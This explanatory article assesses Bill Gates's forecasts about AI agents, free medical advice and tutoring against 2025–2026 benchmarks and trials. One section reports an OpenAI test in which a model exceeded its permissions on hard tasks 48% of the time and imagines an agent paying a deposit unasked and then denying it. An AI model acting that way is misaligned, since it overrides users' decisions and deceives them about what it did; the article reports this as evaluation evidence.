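# Bill Gates's predictions about AI agents and AI replacing doctors and teachers

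## What exactly did Bill Gates predict, and by when?

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft in 1975 and now chairs the Gates Foundation, a charity that works mostly on global health and, in the United States, on education. Since early 2023 he has made several public forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). He expects people to ask one assistant for what they need instead of opening separate apps, and he expects the advice of a great doctor or tutor to become free. He also expects machines to take over a large part of human work. In 2025 he was half excited and half unsettled by that prospect, and by 2026 he was openly warning about it. Many people know these forecasts only from headlines, some of which are wrong.

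A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write and reason in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. An AI agent is software that takes a request in ordinary language and carries out the steps itself, across several programs, using information about the user. Besides suggesting a flight to Lisbon, as a language model can, an agent should book it, put it in the calendar and notify the hotel.

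Gates had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016, but he was slow to be convinced by language models. He admitted at an education conference in April 2023 that he had looked at the company's GPT-3 model and assumed the approach must have some limit. In mid-2022 he challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, a college-level test for American high-school students, without special training on the questions. He thought this would take two or three years, but it took a few months. In his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates recalled watching the model get 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and then write answers to six open ones. An outside expert gave the exam a 5, the top mark. Gates decided that he had seen the biggest advance in technology since the graphical user interface, which replaced typed commands with windows and icons.

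Gates has mixed interests in the matter. He stepped down as Microsoft's chief executive in 2000 and left its board in 2020, but in the April 2023 talk he described daily emails to Microsoft and other AI developers about maths problems that their models got wrong. By July 2023, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023). Klein (2026), in *In Defence of Bill Gates*, writes that the foundation's trust sold its last Microsoft stock in 2026, but Gates's personal holdings are separate from the trust's.

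The foundation matters more here than the shares. Gates named health and education as the two fields where the foundation most wants to use AI, and GeekWire reported in August 2026 that it is working to make AI models perform as well in African languages as in English. So when he forecasts free medical advice and free tutoring, he is predicting the success of work his own charity funds. His recent warnings are harder to explain by self-interest. In a New York Times interview, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he accused the industry of playing down the dangers because it needs to raise money.

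### The forecasts with a date

According to his own transcript of a talk at the ASU+GSV Summit in San Diego, Gates said that over the next 18 months AI would arrive "as a teacher's aide and give feedback on writing", and that help with maths would follow. On reading, he expected AI to stun people as "a reading research assistant", which sounds like help for someone who can already read. He also said that AI would become as good a tutor as any human, but he set no date for that or for AI teaching a child to read. CNBC's April 2023 report on the talk said he saw chatbots on track to help children learn to read within 18 months, and that deadline has been widely repeated. Ravitch (2023), a historian of education and a critic of his school projects, passed the story on with some scorn.

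The 18-month forecast was also fairly safe. A month earlier, in his March 2023 essay, Gates had written that teachers were already using ChatGPT to comment on students' writing.

Gates predicted in a November 2023 essay that the shift to AI agents would happen within five years. He told GeekWire much the same thing in August 2026 ("You'll just go to your personal agent") but gave no deadline.

Gates's newest dated forecast is about robots. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, the version of his August essay that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio ran, Gates (2026) expects robots to start competing with people for some physical jobs, such as those in construction and hospitality, by the end of the decade. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) summarised this as a forecast about some construction and hospitality *tasks*, which is a weaker claim because a task, such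 as carrying plasterboard upstairs, is only one part of a job.

Gates rarely spelled out what would count as success, so the tests in the last column are strict readings of his words.

| Forecast | Made | Due | What would count as fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers largely fix AI's invented facts and wrong answers in maths | March 2023 | March 2025 | Leading models seldom invent facts or fail at ordinary maths problems |
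| AI transforms how people teach and learn | March 2023 | 2028 to 2033 | Students who use it score clearly higher, across many schools |
| AI serves as a teacher's aide and gives feedback on writing | April 2023 | October 2024 | Ordinary schools use AI to comment on students' essays |
| A personal agent takes the place of separate apps | November 2023 | November 2028 | Most people begin everyday computer tasks by telling an agent what they want |
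| Great medical advice and great tutoring become free and commonplace | February 2025 | About February 2035 | Most people can get help as good as a great doctor's or tutor's at almost no cost |
| Robots begin to compete with people in construction and hospitality | August 2026 | End of the decade | Builders and hotels buy robots, at a competitive price, for work that they would otherwise pay people to do |

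Some of these forecasts are much easier to meet than others. A few dozen hotels with robot cleaners might be enough to satisfy "begin to compete". The 2035 forecast is far more demanding because Gates used the words "great", "free" and "commonplace" together, so neither mediocre free advice nor superb advice at $200 a month would meet it. Gates himself supplied a test for education when he complained in the March 2023 essay that computers had not yet meaningfully improved any measure of students' achievement.

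Several of his boldest statements are not in the table because they have no date. People can show that such forecasts are late, but not that they are wrong. In December 2026, for example, Gates wrote in *My open letter to Congress about AI* that AI will "soon" be substantially better than people at most tasks.

### What he told Brooks and Fallon

Gates's forecast about doctors and teachers dates from two conversations in February 2025, when he was promoting his memoir, *Source Code*. On 3 February he spoke at Harvard with Arthur Brooks, a professor there. Harvard Magazine's *Bill Gates on AI and Innovation* (2025) quotes him as saying that "intelligence will be completely free". He uses "free intelligence" to mean a time when expert advice costs almost nothing because AI supplies it. He presented it as a continuation of the digital revolution, built on the same chips and internet.

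Gates told Brooks that there would eventually be no shortage of doctors, and that in medicine the machine would "probably be superior to humans" because some medical decisions require more knowledge than one person can hold. This was his strongest claim about doctors in either conversation, and the only timing he gave for it was "eventually". The university's own report, Harvard Gazette's *Even Bill Gates thinks AI is a little scary* (2025), instead emphasized his hope that free intelligence would soon ease shortages in medicine and teaching.

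The same month, he appeared on *The Tonight Show*, Jimmy Fallon's talk show on NBC. According to the partial transcript in Grabien's *Bill Gates*, he compared intelligence to computing, which used to be expensive and then became basically free. He said that intelligence was still rare ("a great doctor, a great teacher"), but that "over the next decade" AI would make it free and commonplace, in the form of great medical advice and great tutoring. He called this profound because it addresses particular problems, such as shortages of doctors and mental health professionals. He also worried about what jobs would be like and asked whether people should work only two or three days a week. He did not know whether society could shape the change, and he thought people had good reason to find it a bit scary.

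When Fallon asked whether the world would still need humans, Gates replied, "Not for most things," according to Windows Central's *Bill Gates says AI will replace humans "for most things"*. Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates says humans will not be needed for "most things" thanks to AI* gives more of his answer. "Well, we'll decide," Gates said, explaining that people would reserve some things for themselves, such as baseball, because nobody would want to watch computers play it. But making things, moving things and growing food would "over time" be "basically solved problems".

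There are three separate claims in that exchange, and it is easy to run them together.

Gates's prediction that expertise will become free is about price and supply, and it is the only one of these predictions with a deadline. It does not imply that anyone will lose a job. In April 2023, Gates pointed out that most people in Africa never meet a doctor. A free system that advised them would not take patients away from any doctor.

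Gates predicted that the world will not need humans for most things, which is a claim about what machines will be able to do. He gave no date beyond "over time", and the examples he then gave were manufacturing, transport and farming, not medicine or teaching.

That people will reserve some things for themselves is a claim about choice. The baseball example only works if machines *could* play and the audience would still rather watch people. (By August 2026 he had turned this aside into a policy proposal called "Human Reserved", for work that society keeps for people even where machines could do it.)

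Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two. A hospital might give away excellent AI advice and still hire more doctors, because patients who get a diagnosis then want treatment. Or machines might become able to do nearly everything, but voters might still reserve most work for people.

### How the headlines changed it

In March 2025 CNBC published an article about the two interviews. NBC DFW's *Bill Gates*, a Dallas television station's copy of the article, has the headline that made the forecast famous: within 10 years, "AI will replace many doctors and teachers". Gates does not use the word "replace" in any of the remarks the article quotes. The opening sentence, which says humans would no longer be needed for most things "over the next decade", is also inaccurate because it attaches the date from his statement about free advice to his answer about humans.

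The step from free advice to fewer doctors is CNBC's inference. It has some basis, since fewer people may pay a doctor if superb advice is free, and Gates had just told a television audience that the world would not need humans for most things. But in print he had said nearly the opposite. In his March 2023 essay, he wrote that AI would enhance but "never" replace what students and teachers do together in the classroom, and he listed teaching and caring for patients among the things software will never do. He may have changed his mind by 2025, but he did not retract this view in either interview, and the hope of easing shortages is consistent with it.

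Later coverage dropped the word "many", and within about two months Gates's remark about the price of advice had become a forecast that two professions would disappear. The Australian site The Nightly ran Huddleston's CNBC text in *Bill Gates*, under a headline claiming that AI "will replace doctors and teachers". Tech.co's *Bill Gates* (2025) reported that this would probably happen "in the near future". Business Today (2025) described Gates as warning that the shift was inevitable and imminent.

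Much the same thing had happened in 2023, when a date that Gates gave for feedback on writing was applied to learning to read, which is much broader. In *Gates*, Jacobs (2023) credits CNBC's story about the 18 months to Tom Huddleston Jr., who also wrote the 2025 article. Other outlets went further, including International Business Times UK in *Bill Gates says AI chatbots like ChatGPT can replace human teachers* (2023).

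The interviews also led to a list of jobs that Gates supposedly considers safe from AI, most often coders, energy experts and biologists. *5 Jobs AI Can't Replace According to Bill Gates* (Sharma, 2025) ties a list of this kind to the Fallon interview, but no recorded source for it has been found. Accounts of the broadcast from Grabien, Windows Central and Laptop Mag mention only baseball as something Gates expects people to keep. Coders would also be a strange choice for him, because by August 2026 he counted software engineering among the jobs that AI could hit early, according to Redmond Channel Partner. He also told the New York Times that Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, is now in a meaningful sense a better programmer than he is.

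### His earlier record

Gates told Fallon that people once laughed at him for predicting a computer on everyone's desk. That prediction came true, at least in rich countries. With AI, some developments have come sooner than he predicted and others later.

Gates underestimated how quickly language models would improve, first when he dismissed GPT-3 and again when he expected AI to need two or three years to pass the biology exam. He probably also underestimated how soon the larger dangers could arrive. In March 2023 he wrote that the recent breakthroughs had not brought us substantially closer to "strong" AI, meaning systems that can do everything a human brain can. In August 2026 he told GeekWire that he used to think loss of control over AI was "many years from now" but was no longer sure.

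Gates was too optimistic about how soon AI would become reliable. In his March 2023 essay, he noted that AI had recommended hotels that did not exist and failed at maths problems that required abstract reasoning. He expected developers to have largely fixed such faults in less than two years. AI has since become much better at maths, but the problem of invented facts lasted longer. In March 2025, as his deadline passed, CNBC still described the best AI programs as "rife with errors".

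Agents are Gates's longest-running forecast. He first wrote about them in 1995, in his book *The Road Ahead*, according to Laptop Mag. In the March 2023 essay, he still judged a personal agent "not feasible yet" because training and running the models cost too much. In November 2023, he predicted that agents would arrive within five years.

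## How much of the forecast about AI agents has come true?

Gates made his forecast about agents in a blog essay of 9 November 2023, *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*. He complained that software was still "pretty dumb" because people had to choose the right app for each task. Word can help someone draft a business proposal, but it can't buy cinema tickets or arrange a party. He wrote that within five years people "won't have to use different apps for different tasks". They would tell the device what they want, and software that knows a lot about their lives would do it.

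Taken literally, "won't have to" only requires that an agent could do the work, even if most people in 2028 still open their apps out of habit. But Gates also predicts in the essay that agents will replace search sites and word processors, which can't happen unless people switch. As of December 2026, how much of the forecast has come true depends heavily on which reading is used.

Gates distinguished agents from bots. A bot, as he defined it, works inside one app, responds to a request or a trigger word, and doesn't remember how the person used it before. His example was Clippy, the assistant in Microsoft Office. An agent works across apps, remembers what the user does, and makes suggestions before anyone asks, although the user "will always make the final decisions". Gates had been thinking about such software for nearly 30 years, since around the time of *The Road Ahead*, but he believed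 that only recent advances in AI had made it practical.

Gates expected agents to matter most in four areas. In health care, they would help patients judge how serious a problem is and whether to see someone, and help clinicians make decisions. He expected these agents to arrive later than others because mistakes can kill. In education, they would tutor students, for example by using Minecraft to teach the volume of shapes, and take paperwork off teachers, but he wrote that software would not replace teachers. For productivity, an agent would do what an executive's personal assistant does, such as offering to send flowers to a friend who has had surgery. In shopping and entertainment, it would, for example, read camera reviews, recommend a model and order it.

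### Why agents would upend the software business

Gates predicted that agents would be the next computing platform, meaning the technology on which other companies build their apps, as they do on Windows or Android. He expected agents to replace search sites because they would be better at finding and summarising information, and many shopping sites because they could compare every seller. They would also replace word processors and spreadsheets, which Microsoft itself sells. Search advertising, social networks, shopping and productivity software would merge into one business.

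The reasoning is that the company that receives a shopper's request first influences which sellers the shopper sees. A person who types "camera" into a search engine sees adverts, and a person who opens Amazon sees what Amazon wants to sell. If that person asks an agent instead, the agent's maker decides which shops get a chance at the sale. Gates was blunter in May 2023, when Reuters' *Bill Gates says top AI agent will replace search, shopping sites* (2023) quoted him as saying, "You'll never go to Amazon." He talked then about a race to build the top agent, but by November he expected many competing agents and no dominant company.

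Gates also predicted that people would create apps by describing them to an agent, which would write the code and publish the result. This prediction has probably held up better than any other in the essay. Even so, Gates told GeekWire in August 2026 that Claude Code had shocked him.

### What was missing in 2023

Gates acknowledged in the essay that several problems were unsolved. Nobody knew how to store the information a personal agent needs. Gates thought this would take a new type of database that could capture a person's interests and relationships, retrieve them quickly and keep them private. He did not know whether people would have one agent or several, such as a therapist agent separate from the maths tutor. There was no standard way for different people's agents to exchange information, so two agents could not easily find an evening when both owners were free. Agents also cost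 too much and made up facts.

Choosing between one agent and several is hard. A single agent with information about someone's health, money and friends can give much better advice than one that has only their calendar, but it can also leak much more. Separate agents would limit the damage from a leak, but the one that books travel might choose a walking holiday for someone with a bad knee because only the health agent has that information.

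Gates left most of the questions about privacy and values open. He asked who owns the data people share with an agent, whether the police could use it as evidence, when an agent should refuse an instruction that might harm its user or somebody else, and who would choose the values that companies build into agents. He also gave the example of agents arranging a meeting between two friends. Neither friend would want their agent to reveal that they are busy on Tuesday with other people and would rather not invite the other.

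The storage problem was still unsolved in August 2026, according to Gates. He told GeekWire that a key step would be lasting memory that works across different contexts, and that AI still lacks the knowledge of its user that a human assistant would have.

### Booking a trip in late 2026

Gates used holiday planning to show the difference between a bot and an agent. A travel bot finds hotels within a budget. An agent would suggest destinations and book restaurants based on when the person is travelling and whether they like going back to the same place.

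Software could do a good part of this by July 2025, when OpenAI added an agent to ChatGPT. New Atlas reported that the agent could check a calendar, research flights and hotels, book restaurants and draft emails, with the user approving some steps. It prompted users to log in when a website required an account login, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). OpenAI had also trained it to ask before buying anything and to refuse banking tasks, a spokesperson told Sherwood News.

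OpenAI released its newer agents, Dots, in September 2026. Each is always on and has its own cloud computer (TechSpot, *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases without waiting for a prompt, depending on which accounts the user lets them access (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Their main rival is Meta's Muse. Both can access a user's email, logins and calendar (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026).

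| Step | What the user must allow | Can products of late 2026 do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find free dates | Reading the calendar | Yes |
| Suggest a place this person would enjoy | A lasting record of past trips, tastes and budget | Partly, because memory is still weak |
| Compare flights and hotels | Web browsing | Yes |
| Book and pay | Logins, passport details and a payment card | Yes, ideally with the user's approval each time |
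| Reserve restaurants | Use of the user's name and booking accounts | Yes |
| Write to the hotel and fellow travellers | Sending email | Yes |
| Rebook after a delay | Flight alerts at any hour and standing permission to spend | Partly, since few people would give that permission lightly |

"Yes" here means that a product can do a step, but a trip needs all seven steps to go right. If an agent got each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the trip without a mistake only about 70% of the time.

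### How often agents finish the job

The best recent evidence on reliability is ShellBench, a test that the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners published on 24 November 2026. Its 100 tasks draw on more than 10 million anonymised requests people made to agents. According to Koc's *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (2026), an agent gets a request, typically 43 words long, and a messy workspace of about 188 files, including emails, receipts, spreadsheets and calendar exports. Most tasks contain a complication, such as an outdated record or a phishing attempt. On 90 of the tasks, the agent passes only if it meets every required criterion.

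OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, with 62.5% of attempts passed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was close behind at 61.9%.

The repeated attempts are more informative than the ranking. Koc reports that when GPT-6 Astra tried each task three times, it succeeded at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%. If every task had been equally hard, a model with the same overall pass rate would have succeeded all three times on only about 24%, so the failures are concentrated in particular tasks. The model completed roughly half of the tasks every time, failed about a quarter every time, and had mixed results on the remaining quarter. Some of that variation may come from the grading, since each run was judged only once. People can live with an assistant like this if they learn which tasks to give it. The tasks it completes only some of the time are the dangerous ones, because a past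 success tells the user little about whether it will succeed again.

Some of the failures were also fairly mild. In one task, the agents had to choose a restaurant for a group dinner, and 522 of 531 attempts picked the right one. Only 152 attempts passed, mostly because the others did not name the files that supported the choice. That omission would matter in accounting, but probably not to someone choosing a restaurant.

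OpenClaw has a stake in the results because it makes one of the five harnesses tested. A harness is the software that lets a model read files and use tools. In *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026), OpenClaw's harness scored highest, at 45.2%, but the lowest scored 42.9%, so the choice of harness hardly matters.

Scores are higher on OpenAI's *LifeVal*, a test of everyday tasks such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork. The Korean developer Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, extracted the data behind LifeVal's charts. OpenAI chose the 169 tasks with the help of time-use surveys and a poll that asked 3,995 people where they would want an assistant. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3%. GPT-5.4 reached 73.0% in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 80.6% in September.

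That is a big gain in nine months, although nearly all of it came early, and the last step added only 0.6 points. Park also warns against reading 80.6% as the share of tasks completed, because it is an average score that may include partial credit. Partial credit probably explains some of the gap between the same model's scores on the two tests. An agent that fills in nine-tenths of a benefits form might earn most of the points on LifeVal but would fail under ShellBench's rules.

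Tests on live websites have given worse results. In ClawBench, from April 2026, agents had to do things like book a flight or apply for a job. The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, finished 33% of the tasks, according to Neurohive's *ClawBench*. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figure is mainly a reminder that real websites are harder than copies of them. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* points out that low scores can mislead, because an agent that could have done the task may fail when a site asks it to prove that it is human. It also notes that benchmarks can overstate agents' abilities, since developers can train for anything precise enough to grade automatically.

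### Have people stopped opening apps?

AI agents have probably reached only a small part of the public so far. Dots are little more than two months old, and even if a very popular agent such as Muse had signed up 10 million people in the US and Canada, that would be less than 3% of the two countries' population of about 385 million. Some of those users would surely try it once and go back to their apps.

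The forecast could still come true if use grows fast enough. Ewington-Pitsos describes the general public's use of agents as growing exponentially throughout 2026. Starting from an assumed 10 million, the number of users would have to double a little faster than every six months to include half the population of the two countries by November 2028. That is possible for a popular product. But Gates's forecast, read strictly, requires people to *begin* everyday tasks with an agent out of habit, which is much more than having an account.

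Cost has been one obstacle, but it is falling. Dots were at first available only on OpenAI's $100-a-month plan. On 2 December 2026 the company extended them to its $20-a-month subscribers and launched them in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Forlini reports that a month earlier the head of ChatGPT's consumer business had called them "compute-heavy" and said that a wide release would need a breakthrough in efficiency. Park found that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest setting, cost an estimated $20.04 for each attempt at a LifeVal task, about the price of a month's subscription. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Sol, which it says costs about a seventh as much as Astra on harder everyday tasks.

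Gates was right to expect several rivals, and he looks right that competition would push prices down. It is less clear that $20 a month covers the cost of providing an assistant. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year, according to a report in The Information that Forlini cites. Gates also said that "anyone who's online" would be able to have an assistant, but many of those people can't spend $20 a month on one.

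Gates's forecast is close to coming true if read literally. Someone with a subscription and some patience can already hand over many errands that used to require four or five apps, and almost two years remain to make this dependable. If the forecast means that agents will replace apps, the change has barely started. For now, agents mostly operate other companies' software for the user. Dots themselves are a feature inside the ChatGPT app, and Capelouto (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* that they also connect to the workplace apps Slack and Microsoft Teams.

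Agents could use software on people's behalf for a long time without ruining the companies that make it. If an agent keeps the household budget in a spreadsheet that nobody in the family opens, the family may still pay for the spreadsheet. A search site that depends on advertising is at greater risk, because an agent doing the searching is not a customer who might click on an advert. Gates's prediction that agents will upend the software industry is therefore more convincing for search and shopping than for Word or Excel.

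In August 2026 Gates still expected personal agents to replace separate apps. He told GeekWire that people will eventually stop buying things themselves, because an agent can weigh many more options and makes shopping easier. He now lists fewer things that agents lack than he did in 2023, but memory is still one of them.

### Whose side is the agent on?

The industry has promised all this before, an objection Gates raised in his essay and answered by saying that agents would be "dramatically better" than Clippy. The technology writer Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, also recalls years of broken promises about assistants. He was looking forward to Dots but was confused by a product that seemed split between work and play. Their cute, colourful faces reminded him of a failed character that Microsoft had made for its Copilot assistant. Gates has the stronger case on ability, since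 Clippy could not have booked a restaurant. Siegler's complaint is about whether people will see what an agent is for, which test scores don't measure.

A more serious worry is that agents may serve advertisers rather than users. *Bill Gates on why AI agents are better than Clippy*, a post on Doug Belshaw's blog, highlights Gates's remark that nobody wants adverts based on something they told their therapist agent. In the same essay, Gates expected people to pay for most agents, which would give companies a reason to put users first. That reasoning works for a subscription like OpenAI's, at least while subscriptions cover the company's costs. It is much less reassuring about Muse, because Meta makes nearly all of its money from advertising. An agent that chooses someone's camera, hotel and dinner could steer their spending more effectively than an advert, and they might never see the options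 it left out.

In 2023 Gates worried less about rogue agents than about criminals using obedient ones. Evidence since then suggests that he should have worried about both. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 15.7% of all attempts in ShellBench failed at least one safety check. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a separate test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in the public product, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

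A perfect score on one test is encouraging, but the test covers only the situations the testers thought of. TechSpot reported that OpenAI delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns less than a day before it unveiled Dots. An agent that books holidays needs a person's email, passwords and payment card. If it took "sort out the hotel" as permission to pay a non-refundable deposit, then denied paying it, the user might find out only from the bank. Gates's assurance that the user will always make the final decision holds only if the agent asks before it acts.

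## Can AI do the work of doctors and teachers?

A doctor's or teacher's job combines many tasks, such as reading a scan or marking an essay, with responsibility for other people. A family doctor listens, examines, prescribes, fills in forms and takes the blame when something goes wrong. A primary-school teacher explains fractions, breaks up fights and notices which child has come in without breakfast.

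In 2025, Gates predicted that great medical advice and tutoring would become free within a decade. His prediction was about tasks, while the headlines about AI replacing doctors and teachers were about jobs. Good advice from AI won't necessarily replace those jobs, because patients may not follow it, pupils may not learn from it, and hospitals and schools may want as many staff as before. So far, AI gives very good advice, but the people who use it do not reliably fare better, and there is little sign that either profession is shrinking because of it.

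### Diagnosis

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of an AI system called MAI-DxO. The system simulates a panel of clinical experts (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026). Microsoft's researchers tested it on simulations of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both the AI and the physicians in the comparison started with partial information, then asked questions and ordered tests until they were ready to name the disease. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could look things up. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for the physicians.

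The Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports a criticism from the news site TechCrunch that a real hospital would give such hard cases to specialists or a team, not to generalists. The criticism is fair, but it matters less for the patients Gates has in mind, who have no specialist to go to. Doctors also did much worse without reference works, getting only 22% right. In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) described the system as more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians, but on the hard cases it is about 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who can use textbooks and the internet.

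EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation could not show whether patients would get better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

AI has already been tested on real patients in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

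Interim results from the same trial had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. This is one of the clearest cases of AI taking over much of a medical task. But radiologists also read other kinds of scans and take biopsies, so reading 44% fewer mammograms would not reduce the number of radiologists needed by anything close to 44%.

### What happens when people use the advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to respond to medical scenarios as if they were at home. The participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models. The rest used their normal methods, and most relied on a web search or their own knowledge.

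When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The group without chatbots did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did about equally badly at deciding what to do next.

Many of the problems arose in the conversations between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

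These models, the best known of which was GPT-4o, were old by late 2026, and a newer one might draw out the missing details. But more medical knowledge alone wouldn't help much, because the models named a relevant condition nearly every time they had all the details. Bean and colleagues also got better scores when they replaced the human users with simulated ones, which is a reason to be careful with Microsoft's simulated cases.

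A trained clinician should be better than a layperson at using AI advice. Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested this. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. A tool called AI Consult checks the officer's notes during the visit and shows a red alert if something looks wrong or harmful. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda had earlier tried software with fixed rules, but it did not work well across the variety of situations that its clinicians face.

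In the first large study, which covered 39,849 visits, doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026).

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial of patient outcomes in 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the AI group had five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The difference could still be due to chance.

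When only one patient in 50 has a treatment failure, even an excellent adviser can do little to lower that rate. The AI did make the officers' notes more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the AI's outputs safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but the officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of those cases.

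The AI cost about four US cents per patient, so Gates's price forecast has nearly come true in these clinics, well ahead of 2035. If the estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 is right, each failure avoided cost about $8 in AI use, which would be good value even if the effect is small.

### Where there are too few doctors

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu and colleagues. With so few doctors, the region has little reason to worry about AI putting them out of work.

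This shortage is the reason for Horizon 1000, a joint project of the Gates Foundation and OpenAI that is starting with the government of Rwanda. Gates announced it in January in *A big announcement on AI in Africa* (2026). The two organisations are committing $50 million in money, technology and technical help, and aim to reach 1,000 primary-care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, which works out at $50,000 per clinic. In July, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) listed it among the foundation's main projects in the country, but the partners do not appear to have published any results for patients yet.

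In Rwanda that month, Gates argued that Africa should get medical AI from the start, because waiting until rich countries had benefited would widen the gap in health, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). He has a good argument for improving the quality of care as well as access to it. Agweyu and colleagues note that in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached the health system.

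The Kenyan trial still gives reason for caution about how much to expect. Penda had spent years on digital records and quality control before it added AI. A clinic with poorer care might gain more from the same advice, or it might have no reliable electricity to run the software. AI also can't supply the medicine it recommends. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Bishop (2026) reports in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* that the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, admitted that savings from AI could not make up for the billions that governments had cut from global health.

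### AI as a tutor

AI tutoring has done well in several trials. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and tested them before and after on material for the GRE, an American graduate school admission exam. The AI tutors taught by text, using only two fairly simple prompts. Learning gains from AI and human tutoring were equivalent, defined here as differing by less than a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely results are spread.

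People preparing for the GRE want to learn, but not all schoolchildren do, so a trial in Sierra Leone is more relevant to ordinary schools. Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI randomly assigned 48 maths classrooms either to use Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to carry on as usual. On a final test without AI, the classes that had used Guided Learning scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). That is enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of it.

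Google was testing its own product, and about a fifth of the 1,763 enrolled pupils were missing from the analysis. The result is still impressive for eight weeks. But teachers set the objectives, paired the pupils and led discussions, so the trial tested AI together with a teacher.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial with 165 pupils in which humans supervised the AI even more closely. Expert tutors checked each message the AI drafted and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it. Pupils taught this way solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. An AI that drafts this well might let one tutor help many more children, provided that checking messages takes less time than writing them.

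EdSurge's *AI won't replace educators but it is changing how students learn* quotes researchers who ran a physics trial cautioning that structured AI tutoring may not suit work that combines several complex concepts.

### AI in ordinary schools

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed the wider evidence in November 2026. They collected 1,686 papers on AI in education, of which only 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect. Students were more likely to learn when AI explained things or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. In one study, Turkish high-school students who had practised with a general chatbot did worse in an exam they took without it. In another, American undergraduates who used AI to study an unfamiliar topic still knew more a week later than those who had used traditional resources.

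Most of the new studies took place in colleges, and none of the evidence shows whether gains last. Broader claims deserve even more suspicion. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports an audit of 39 studies that pool other studies of AI in education. All of them reported positive results, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

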